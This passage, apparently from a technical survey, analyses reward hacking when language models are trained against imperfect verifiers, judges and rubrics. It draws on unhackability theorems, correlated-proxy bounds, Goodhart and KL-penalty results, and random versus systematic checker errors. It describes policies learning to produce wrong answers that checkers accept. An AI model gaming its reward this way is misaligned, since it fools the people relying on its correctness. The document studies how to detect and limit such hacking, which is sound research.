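Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. One of the rewards may be trivial, meaning that every policy in the set gets the same value, or the two may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. According to the theorem, if the set of policies is large enough to contain an open set, these are the only unhackable pairs.

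A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The change can involve any combination of actions and states, as long as the probabilities in each state still add up to 1. The theorem makes no assumption about how the environment moves from state to state.

The abstract of Skalse and colleagues' paper shortens the theorem to the claim that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant. Taken literally, that is false, because a non-constant reward and its double rank all policies the same way and so are unhackable. The abstract also mentions only the set of all policies, whereas the theorem covers many smaller sets, such as all policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum. Suppose a policy answers correctly 90% of the time, gives wrong answers that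 the check accepts 5% of the time, and fails the check otherwise. If the first two shares change to 80% and 16%, the reward rises from 0.95 to 0.96 while correctness falls by ten percentage points.

### Why it holds for text

The proof relies on expected reward being a sum of probabilities times rewards. In the bandit, the argument has five steps.

1. Describe a change of policy as a list of changes in the probabilities of responses. For each prompt, these add up to zero. The change in expected reward is the sum of each probability change times that response's reward, weighted by how often the prompt occurs.
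2. The changes that leave the expected proxy reward as it was form a plane. Changes on one side of the plane raise the proxy, and changes on the other side lower it. The true reward has a plane of its own.
3. If the two planes differ, they cross and divide the space into four wedges. In one of these, the proxy rises and the true reward falls.
4. If the planes coincide, the two rewards either always move together, which makes them equivalent, or always move in opposite directions, which makes them hackable.
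5. If a change lies in the bad wedge, so does a thousandth of it. A policy with some room in every direction can therefore make that change.

The last step of the proof requires an open set. For a general MDP, Skalse and colleagues must first prove that an open set of policies produces an open set of visit counts, because value is linear in visit counts and not in action probabilities. In their hallway example, averaging the action probabilities of "always go left" and "always go right" produces an agent that chooses afresh at every step, not one that picks a direction and keeps to it. In the bandit, the result is immediate because visit counts are proportional to the probabilities of the responses.

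Text rewards meet the theorem's other conditions. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, which a maximum response length guarantees, and every prompt must have some chance of occurring. The reward may be random, so the theorem covers a judge that scores the same response differently on different days, with the judge's average score as the reward.

Equivalence turns out to be a demanding condition. In the bandit, a true reward u and a verifier's reward r are equivalent only if

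u(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is positive and the same for all prompts, while b can differ from prompt to prompt. If both rewards are 0 or 1, and a prompt has both right and wrong responses, this leaves only u = r on that prompt. A single misjudged response there is enough to make the pair hackable, unless the verifier's reward is trivial.

### A checker with errors and a checker without

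Suppose a checker accepts some wrong answers, and the policy changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong but accepted | 0% | 30% |
| Wrong and rejected | 50% | 30% |
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A tenth of this change would raise the reward by 0.02 and lower correctness by 0.01. This holds for any starting policy with at least 1% correct and 2% rejected responses, because the change would replace those shares.

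False negatives also make a pair hackable. Suppose a checker accepts only "0.5" when "1/2" is equally correct, and a policy writes "0.5" 20% of the time, "1/2" 50% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If the policy changes to writing "0.5" 40% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time, its reward doubles and its correctness falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Training is unlikely to produce this change, because replacing "1/2" with "0.5" would raise the reward more.

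Now suppose the checker is perfect, but the designer values success on one of two prompts three times as much as success on the other.

| | Value | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 50% | 20% |
| Mean reward | | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Weighted value | | 0.425 | 0.375 |

Before the change, the weighted value is (0.2 + 3 × 0.5)/4, where 4 is the total weight. The pair is hackable because no single *a* fits both prompts. Sampling the second prompt three times as often as the first would remove the conflict between the average reward and the weighted value.

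But GRPO changes the weights again. In Bay and Yearick's formula, GRPO's update on a prompt has strength σ, while an update that exactly followed the average reward would have strength σ². GRPO therefore multiplies each prompt's weight by 1/σ, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 3.3 at 10%.

In the example with the perfect checker, a policy that solves both prompts maximises both rewards, so the conflict matters only if the model cannot learn to solve both. With the faulty checker, a policy that always writes wrong answers the checker accepts has a reward of 1 and a correctness of 0.

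### The theorem does not predict training

The theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training moves from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless pairs. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, earning a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but nobody would worry about training finding that policy first. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could weight each pair by the chance that training encounters it, or ignore pairs whose true rewards are nearly equal.

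The theorem also does not measure how bad a verifier is. A checker that accepts one wrong string per prompt and one that accepts half of all wrong answers are both hackable. In both cases the worst policy gets a perfect reward with no correct answers, so the possible loss is also the same. The checkers differ in how easily training finds the errors they accept. In the model of training that Moya and colleagues analyse, a hackable pair appears along the path exactly when, at some point, the growing share of accepted errors reduces correctness by more than rising acceptance increases it.

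A limit on the KL divergence from the reference model doesn't make the rewards unhackable either. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, the set of policies within the limit still contains an open set. The limit does restrict how far a policy can move through the bad wedge. Results on Goodhart's law describe the best policy under a KL penalty.

### Finite sets of policies

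The theorem's conclusion fails for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is non-trivial and unhackable with respect to the first, but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original reward into its opposite. When two policies are first about to switch order, they tie, and the reward at that point has the required properties.

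The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and two non-trivial rewards rank two policies either the same way or in opposite orders, so any two such rewards that rank them differently are hackable.

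For text, the set of policies is finite if each policy always gives the same response to a prompt, as a model does when it always picks its most probable token. Suppose the true reward is 2 for a right answer with clear working, 1 for a right answer with muddled working and 0 for a wrong answer, while the checker gives 1, 1 and 0. With one or two prompts, no change of responses raises the checker's total and lowers the true total. With three, a policy can go from two clear solutions and one wrong answer to three muddled solutions, which raises the checker's total from 2 to 3 and lowers the true total from 4 to 3.

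A policy in training samples its responses, so it lacks even this protection. On a single prompt, its responses can shift from 50% clear and 50% wrong to 10% clear, 60% muddled and 30% wrong. The expected checker reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the expected true reward falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

Saved checkpoints form a finite set, so the existence result applies to choosing among them. But it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the developer's verifier may not be one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves unhackability on a restricted set of policies. Its proof shows that the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy has a true reward at least as high as that of a reference policy.

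### Networks with fewer parameters than responses

The theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which the policies a network can express may not do, even though there are infinitely many of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so an open set must extend in about that many independent directions for a single prompt. A network with a trillion parameters can vary its policy in at most 10¹² directions, so its policies form a thin surface in the space of all policies. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the policies that training can reach.

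Skalse and colleagues give no general answer for such sets, but they show that a pair of rewards can be hackable on some and unhackable on others. One of their examples has three policies, A, B and C. One reward ranks A above B above C, and the other ranks A first and ties B with C. For text, A could always answer correctly, B could always write "I don't know" and C could always be wrong, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and checker rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the set contains only A and the mixtures of B and C, the rewards are unhackable. Adding mixtures of A and C makes them hackable, because a policy that guesses and is right 25% of the time has a higher checker reward than B (0.25 against 0) but a lower true reward (0.5 against 1).

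A version of the proof still works with parameters in place of probabilities. Each expected reward has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest as the parameters change. If neither gradient is zero and they point in different directions, some small change in the parameters raises one reward and lowers the other. If a checker never rejects a correct response, the gradient of its expected reward is the gradient of the rate of correct responses plus the gradient of the rate of accepted errors. This sum points in the same direction as the gradient for correct responses only if every small change in the parameters moves the two rates in a fixed proportion.

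A policy with one adjustable number could satisfy this condition, for instance if 90% of its accepted responses were correct at every setting of that number. A network with billions of parameters would also have to satisfy it at every setting of its parameters, which seems unlikely, though the theorem does not rule it out.

Experiments can show that particular pairs of measures are hackable, because the definition requires only one pair of policies that the two measures rank in opposite orders. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge forms such a pair with the original policy, where the measures are the rubric score and the overall rating without rubrics. A network reached both policies, so the two measures are hackable on its reachable set, whatever the dimension of that set.

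### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* argues that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward would satisfy it. It also argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones, such as the negative of the true reward. Optimising that negative would lower the true reward, but nobody would have called it a proxy.

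The paper therefore defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which for text is the reference model. A reward is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the reference model's responses. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference model. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true reward than the reference model.

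The paper also proves a lower bound on the true reward:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The gains are relative to the reference model, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward over the reference model's responses. The χ² divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of

(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference model) − 1

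A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 999 to this average but only 6.9 to the KL divergence. The bound holds only if every response the new policy can write has nonzero probability under the reference model.

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference model. A policy at divergence χ² can raise the remainder's mean by at most the square-root term, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

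If 40% of a reference model's answers are correct and another 10% are wrong but accepted by the checker, the correlation between the checker's reward and correctness is 0.82. The table applies the bound to two policies that training might produce.

| | Reference | Imitates its passes | Produces more accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 80% | 35% |
| Wrong but accepted | 10% | 20% | 30% |
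| Rejected | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| χ² over the three groups | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Lowest correctness the bound allows | | 65.4% | 34.7% |

For the last policy, the bound is almost exact. It does not promise an improvement, but it limits the damage to about five points.

Calculating χ² over these three groups requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong. A developer who doesn't know that has to use the divergence over whole responses, which is at least as large and usually much larger. In this example, even a perfect pass rate is only one standard deviation above the starting point, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if χ² is below 3, which requires a KL divergence below about 1.4. The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so an average of 0.001 per token over 2,000 tokens gives 2. For long chains of thought, the bound therefore probably can't guarantee any improvement.

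### The language-model experiment

*Correlated Proxies* compared the χ² penalty that the bound suggests with a KL penalty, using five training runs for each setting. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on preference data, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward.

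| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended far below the reference model. With either penalty, the median run ended slightly above it, but the worst runs differed more. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses with those of the reference model, the policies trained with the χ² penalty won 52.0% to 54.0% of the time across runs. With the KL penalty, the range was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs hacked the reward.

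The results for each kind of penalty use the strength that did best on the true reward, which a developer without access to that reward could not identify this way. The stand-in for the true reward was also imperfect, and the researchers did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The proxy was a learned preference model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an answer checker or a test suite would behave.

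A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trains a policy against the worst proxy with a given correlation to the true reward, instead of against one fixed proxy. It reports better worst-case returns than the earlier method across several environments.

### Which definition suits verifiers

The correlation is more useful for comparing verifiers, because Skalse and colleagues' definition puts almost every imperfect verifier, good or bad, in the same category. Suppose again that responses meet 30 of every 100 medical criteria. Given the error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, GPT-OSS-120B's decisions would have a correlation of about 0.81 with the expert panel's, and GPT-4o-mini's about 0.61. This matches the training results, in which the weaker judge did more harm.

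Comparing a policy with the reference model is too lenient a way to evaluate a training run. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge scored lower on HealthBench at the end than at step 200, but it still beat the original model, so this would not count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Skalse and colleagues' definition, applied to the step-200 and final checkpoints, identifies the decline because the training reward kept rising between them. The problem is worse for RLVR, which often starts from a model that fails most problems. A policy could lose much of what it had learned and still beat that model.

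A high correlation can also give false confidence, because it depends on what the reference model writes. In the first example above, the policy began with no accepted errors, so the correlation was 1, and the bound does not apply to a policy that starts to produce them. If the reference model wrote accepted errors 0.1% of the time, the correlation would be 0.998, and the bound would still allow the example's ten-point fall in correctness. At that rate, a developer who labelled 500 of the reference model's responses by hand would have a 61% chance of finding no accepted errors. Labelling a new sample at later checkpoints, when 30% of the responses are accepted errors, would reveal them almost immediately.

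## Goodhart results and the strength of optimisation

A hackable verifier does little harm if training barely changes the policy. Results on Goodhart's law describe what happens to the true reward as optimisation gets stronger. A score between 0 and 1 violates the assumptions behind several of these results.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a run with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a known formula:

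π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so two accepted responses keep the odds they had under the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this a filter. It changes how often the policy passes but not the mix of responses that pass.

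The table applies the formula to a prompt on which the reference model is correct 10% of the time and writes an accepted error 2% of the time.

| β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 8% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 16% | 5% | 1.84 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 2.12 |

The ratio of correct responses to accepted errors is 5 to 1 in every row. The divergence stops rising at ln(1/0.12), about 2.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because the policy only has to stop producing the 88% of responses that fail.

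In the limit of strong optimisation, the share of correct responses to a prompt equals the verifier's precision on the reference model's responses to that prompt. Optimisation therefore lowers correctness only if the responses the verifier accepts are correct less often than the reference model's responses overall, which would take a very bad verifier.

The mix of correct responses and accepted errors stays fixed only within each prompt. If an easy prompt starts with 80% correct responses and no accepted errors, and a hard one with 1% correct responses and 4% accepted errors, errors initially make up about 5% of all accepted responses. In the limit, the policy is always correct on the easy prompt but only 20% of the time on the hard one, so errors rise to 40% of accepted responses. An auditor who pooled the prompts might conclude that training had taught the model to cheat. Li and colleagues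 measured a smaller rise of this kind, 5.7 percentage points, under pure filtering in their test environment.

The filter result also assumes a KL penalty. Without one, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that writes only wrong answers that pass. Even with a penalty, real training can depart from the filter, because an update for one prompt also changes the policy on others.

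### When an accepted error costs more than a success earns

The average value of the responses can fall even as correctness rises in the table. Suppose a correct response is worth 1, an accepted error is worth −10, and a rejected response is worth 0 because nobody uses it. The reference model's average value is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. In the limit it is 0.83 − 1.67 = −0.83. Filtering multiplies the shares of correct responses and accepted errors by the same factor of 8.3, so it multiplies the average loss by 8.3 too.

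Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule for such decisions. Acting on a prediction is worthwhile if its probability of being right is at least

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and c_FN the cost of ignoring a right one. With costs of 10 and 1 the threshold is 91%, and an accepted response here is right only 83% of the time. The user would break even if an error cost five times what a success earns.

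### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. They treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and their answer depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves any average reward you like with as small a KL divergence as you like. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Those responses contribute at least c to the average reward, at a cost of roughly

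(c/t) × ln( c / (t × P(score above t)) )

With c = 10, two example tails give the following divergences.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, P = 1/t² | Light tail, P = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the policy gets its reward from increasingly rare and extreme responses, and the penalty approaches zero. Nearly everything else it writes stays the same, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to where it started, however high the proxy reward goes.

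Text generation meets the theorem's structural conditions, because adding a token has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished string. But a reward between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. A finite set of responses already rules out heavy tails in the strict sense, so they call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and fits a heavy-tailed distribution, which a cap at 1 also prevents.

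Even the learned reward models in the experiments, which have no such cap, looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text that a search found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

The paper's positive result also does not apply to a bounded reward. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Correctness, however, has an upper limit. Independence also fails when both rewards are 0 or 1, because the error can be +1 only on a wrong response and −1 only on a correct one. The error is therefore independent of the true reward only if the verifier makes no errors.

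For bounded rewards, a KL limit does provide a guarantee. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.01 nats, correctness can therefore fall by at most about seven percentage points. At the 2.12 nats in the first table, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

Bounding the reward also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to take huge losses into account. Similarly, a 0/1 verifier gives an error a score of 0 even if its harm is ten times the benefit of a success.

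### Scores with many levels

Because a rubric has more than two reward levels, the true reward can rise and then fall as β decreases, even when every score is between 0 and 1. The factor e^(r/β) gives the most weight to the highest scores, so the policy increasingly concentrates on the responses the judge ranks highest.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference model's responses, and the proxy rearranges these scores among the responses. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true reward equals the win rate against the reference model. The paper's formula gives the following values for two proxies, one that reverses the order of the best half of the responses and one that reverses the order of the worst half.

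| KL divergence | True reward, best half reversed | True reward, worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Both proxies have a correlation of 0.75 with the true reward, so the correlation that *Correlated Proxies* uses to define a proxy does not distinguish them. Yet optimising one leads to near-perfect responses, while optimising the other eventually returns response quality to its starting level.

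To make rubrics more accurate among the best responses, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of responses and add criteria that distinguish them. They then used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With the initial rubric, the model scored 0.300 on HealthBench. Refining the rubric with one pair from a weaker model made little difference (0.291), while one pair from a stronger model raised the score to 0.316 and four diverse pairs from strong models raised it to 0.351. This fits the theory, although the last rubric also drew on more comparisons.

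A judge's errors on the outputs it scores highest can be too rare for anyone to notice before training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that almost always writes good outputs but occasionally writes bad ones that the judge slightly overrates. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad, and the judge scores bad outputs 1.0 and good ones 0.9. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes bad outputs 0.3% of the time. This rises to 13% at β = 0.02 and 96% at β = 0.01.

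Checking more of the original model's outputs is an inefficient remedy because few of them are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, in their example, far fewer labels are enough if the developer also samples outputs that a policy optimised against the judge might produce. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with samples from the original model did not.

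### The geometry of proxy and true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. The visit counts of all policies in an MDP form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. An optimiser that follows steepest ascent moves straight along the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises until the optimiser hits the face, but may fall after it turns.

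For one prompt with three possible responses, the solid is a triangle. Suppose the judge scores a bloated answer 1, a concise one 0.8 and a wrong one 0, while their true values are 0.5, 1 and 0.

| | Start | At the edge | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloated | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| Concise | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| Wrong | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Proxy reward | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

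At first, the policy improves by producing fewer wrong answers. Once it produces none, it can raise the proxy only by replacing concise answers with bloated ones.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this picture into a stopping rule. Training should stop before the first step on which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × |R|

Here θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, and |R| is the length of the proxy reward vector, after subtracting its mean in the single-prompt case. In the example, the left side is 0.75 on the first stretch and 0.14 along the edge. The true angle of 41° gives a right side of 0.49, so the rule stops on reaching the edge, where the true reward is highest. A developer who believed the angle was at most 10° would calculate a right side of 0.13, continue along the edge, and lose the whole improvement.

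They tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of these combinations. The rule prevented every such fall, but it often stopped optimisation too soon and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

To use the rule on text, a developer has to know θ and how far the response probabilities have moved. The rule doesn't work over whole responses, because the length |R| covers every possible string, including pages of gibberish that end in the right answer, while the policy moves among a tiny fraction of them. The left side is so small compared with |R| that the rule stops training at the first step unless θ is practically zero.

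The rule becomes workable when responses are sorted into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. For a verifier that never rejects a correct response, the angle between its reward and correctness is then 60° and the rule's right side is 0.71. The filter's move from 10% correct and 2% accepted errors to 83% and 17% scores 0.76, so the rule allows it. A move from 40% correct and 10% accepted errors to 35% and 30% scores 0.59, so the rule stops it. Both results are right, but calculating them requires the share of accepted errors, and a developer who knows that share can calculate correctness directly.

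Steepest ascent also poorly describes how a language model changes. It would add equal probability to correct responses and accepted errors, raising them from 10% and 2% to 54% and 46%. The KL-regularised optimum instead multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which preserves the reference model's five-to-one ratio of correct responses to accepted errors. But the stopping inequality holds for any path.

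### A quality the rubric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something the designer values. In the paper's model, a state of the world has several attributes. The designer always prefers more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

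One theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because any resources still spent on it could have been used to raise the proxy. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any such proxy eventually pushes the designer's utility below any chosen level.

A medical rubric under a length limit can illustrate both results. Suppose a response has 1,000 words, split between stating facts and explaining them to the patient. The rubric counts only the facts. The designer's utility is √(words on facts) + √(words on explanation), so each extra word of either kind adds less than the one before.

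| Words on facts | Words on explanation | Rubric score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 44.7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 31.6 |

Rewarding facts helps until half the words go to each, and then does harm. Real rubrics only partly meet the theorems' conditions:

| Condition | Does a rubric under a length limit meet it? |
|---|---|
| More of every quality is better | Roughly, though a patient can have too much explanation |
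| The qualities compete for a limited resource | Only if responses come close to the limit |
| The proxy always rises with the qualities it lists | No, it stops rising once the response meets every criterion |
| Trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile | Yes, if extra facts add less and less |
| The omitted quality can fall far enough | Partly, since explanation cannot drop below zero words |
| Optimisation reaches the proxy's maximum | Not necessarily, because a KL penalty or an early stop can prevent it |

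The third condition makes the most difference. If the response can meet every criterion in 600 words, the rubric score is the same however it uses the other 400. Using them all on explanation gives a utility of 44.5, almost the best possible. So a response can have room for qualities the rubric omits if the rubric has a reachable maximum, but not if more words can always earn more credit.

The fifth condition limits the damage. Utility cannot fall below 31.6 in this example, so the arbitrarily large losses in the second theorem are impossible. Such losses could become possible if the omitted quality were a warning that prevents serious harm.

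Length can also be the resource. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained became more complete but much less concise. Anything that takes more words makes a response less concise, so the second condition holds for conciseness well below the length limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy during optimisation so that it always includes the attributes whose improvement matters most at that moment. In the example, the rubric should reward facts until they take up half the response, and then reward explanation. They prove that such updates guarantee improvement if they are frequent enough and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' suggestion to revise rubrics during training.

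### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the standard measurement of the effect. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from its labels. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward relative to the start followed

d × (a − b ln d)

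where a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, since the true reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

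A 0/1 verifier at the KL-regularised optimum would produce a different curve. In the first table, correctness rises quickly, then levels off at 83% and does not fall.

The curves for rubrics look like those of Gao and colleagues. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the same judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

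| Model size | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A judge that was too strict by a constant amount would lower the whole curve equally, so it could not produce this divergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could produce it. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar divergence on HealthBench, where a panel's scores fell as the training reward rose.

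Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model's science score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, and its peak score hardly changed. According to their analysis, leaving out criteria this way only rescales the average advantage. A theorem about the best policy for the average reward would therefore not predict the improvement, which must come from how training proceeds.

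The evidence on 0/1 verifiers is divided. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones the original model already wrote, as the filter predicts. But they also cite experiments in which training greatly increased the rate of accepted errors.

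## Random verifier errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Wrong responses that the verifier accepts may become more common during training, depending largely on whether the policy can learn to produce them. The policy cannot learn to trigger a random error, because the error depends on nothing in the response except whether it is correct. A systematic error follows some other property of the response, such as a keyword or a format, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid.

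### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong response with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b. Correct responses then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, and statisticians call it Youden's index. If the policy is correct with probability s, its average reward is a + J × s, so each extra percentage point of correctness adds 0.007 to the average reward. That average cannot exceed 0.8, but any rise in it means correctness has risen.

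If J is the same for every prompt, this average reward is a rescaled copy of correctness, so the two are equivalent in Skalse and colleagues' sense and therefore unhackable.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rate or Fate?* that, under GRPO with such a verifier, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Wen and colleagues' formula for sound and unsound reasoning gives the same result with α = 1 − b and β = a. The table compares this gap for a perfect verifier and for the one in the example.

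| Policy is correct | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

The loss is larger on very hard and very easy prompts. A perfect verifier would give nearly all responses to these prompts the same mark, and GRPO would amplify the few exceptions. Random errors add exceptions that don't reflect real differences in correctness.

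When J = 0, as with a verifier that accepts or rejects at random, correct and wrong responses earn the same reward on average, so training has no systematic direction. When J is negative, training makes the policy worse. For example, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, wrong responses earn 0.7 on average and correct ones 0.5, so the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7 as the share of correct responses falls from 50% to zero.

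Rad and colleagues describe the whole course of training with one equation for p, the probability of a wrong response:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

η is the learning rate. For any positive J, p shrinks towards zero, so random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The last stage can be very slow, however. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², and if it sometimes does, only in proportion to 1/t. Reducing the remaining errors by a factor of 100 then takes about 100 times as many steps instead of 10. A policy that is never correct on a prompt also stays that way, because p = 1 is a fixed point.

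The equation leaves out the KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives the size of the gap. If the reference model is correct 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the optimal policy is correct 94% of the time with a perfect verifier, 79% with J = 0.7 and 33% with J = 0.3.

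### How much noise models tolerate

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python while flipping some of its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But final accuracy differed among the runs with positive J. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

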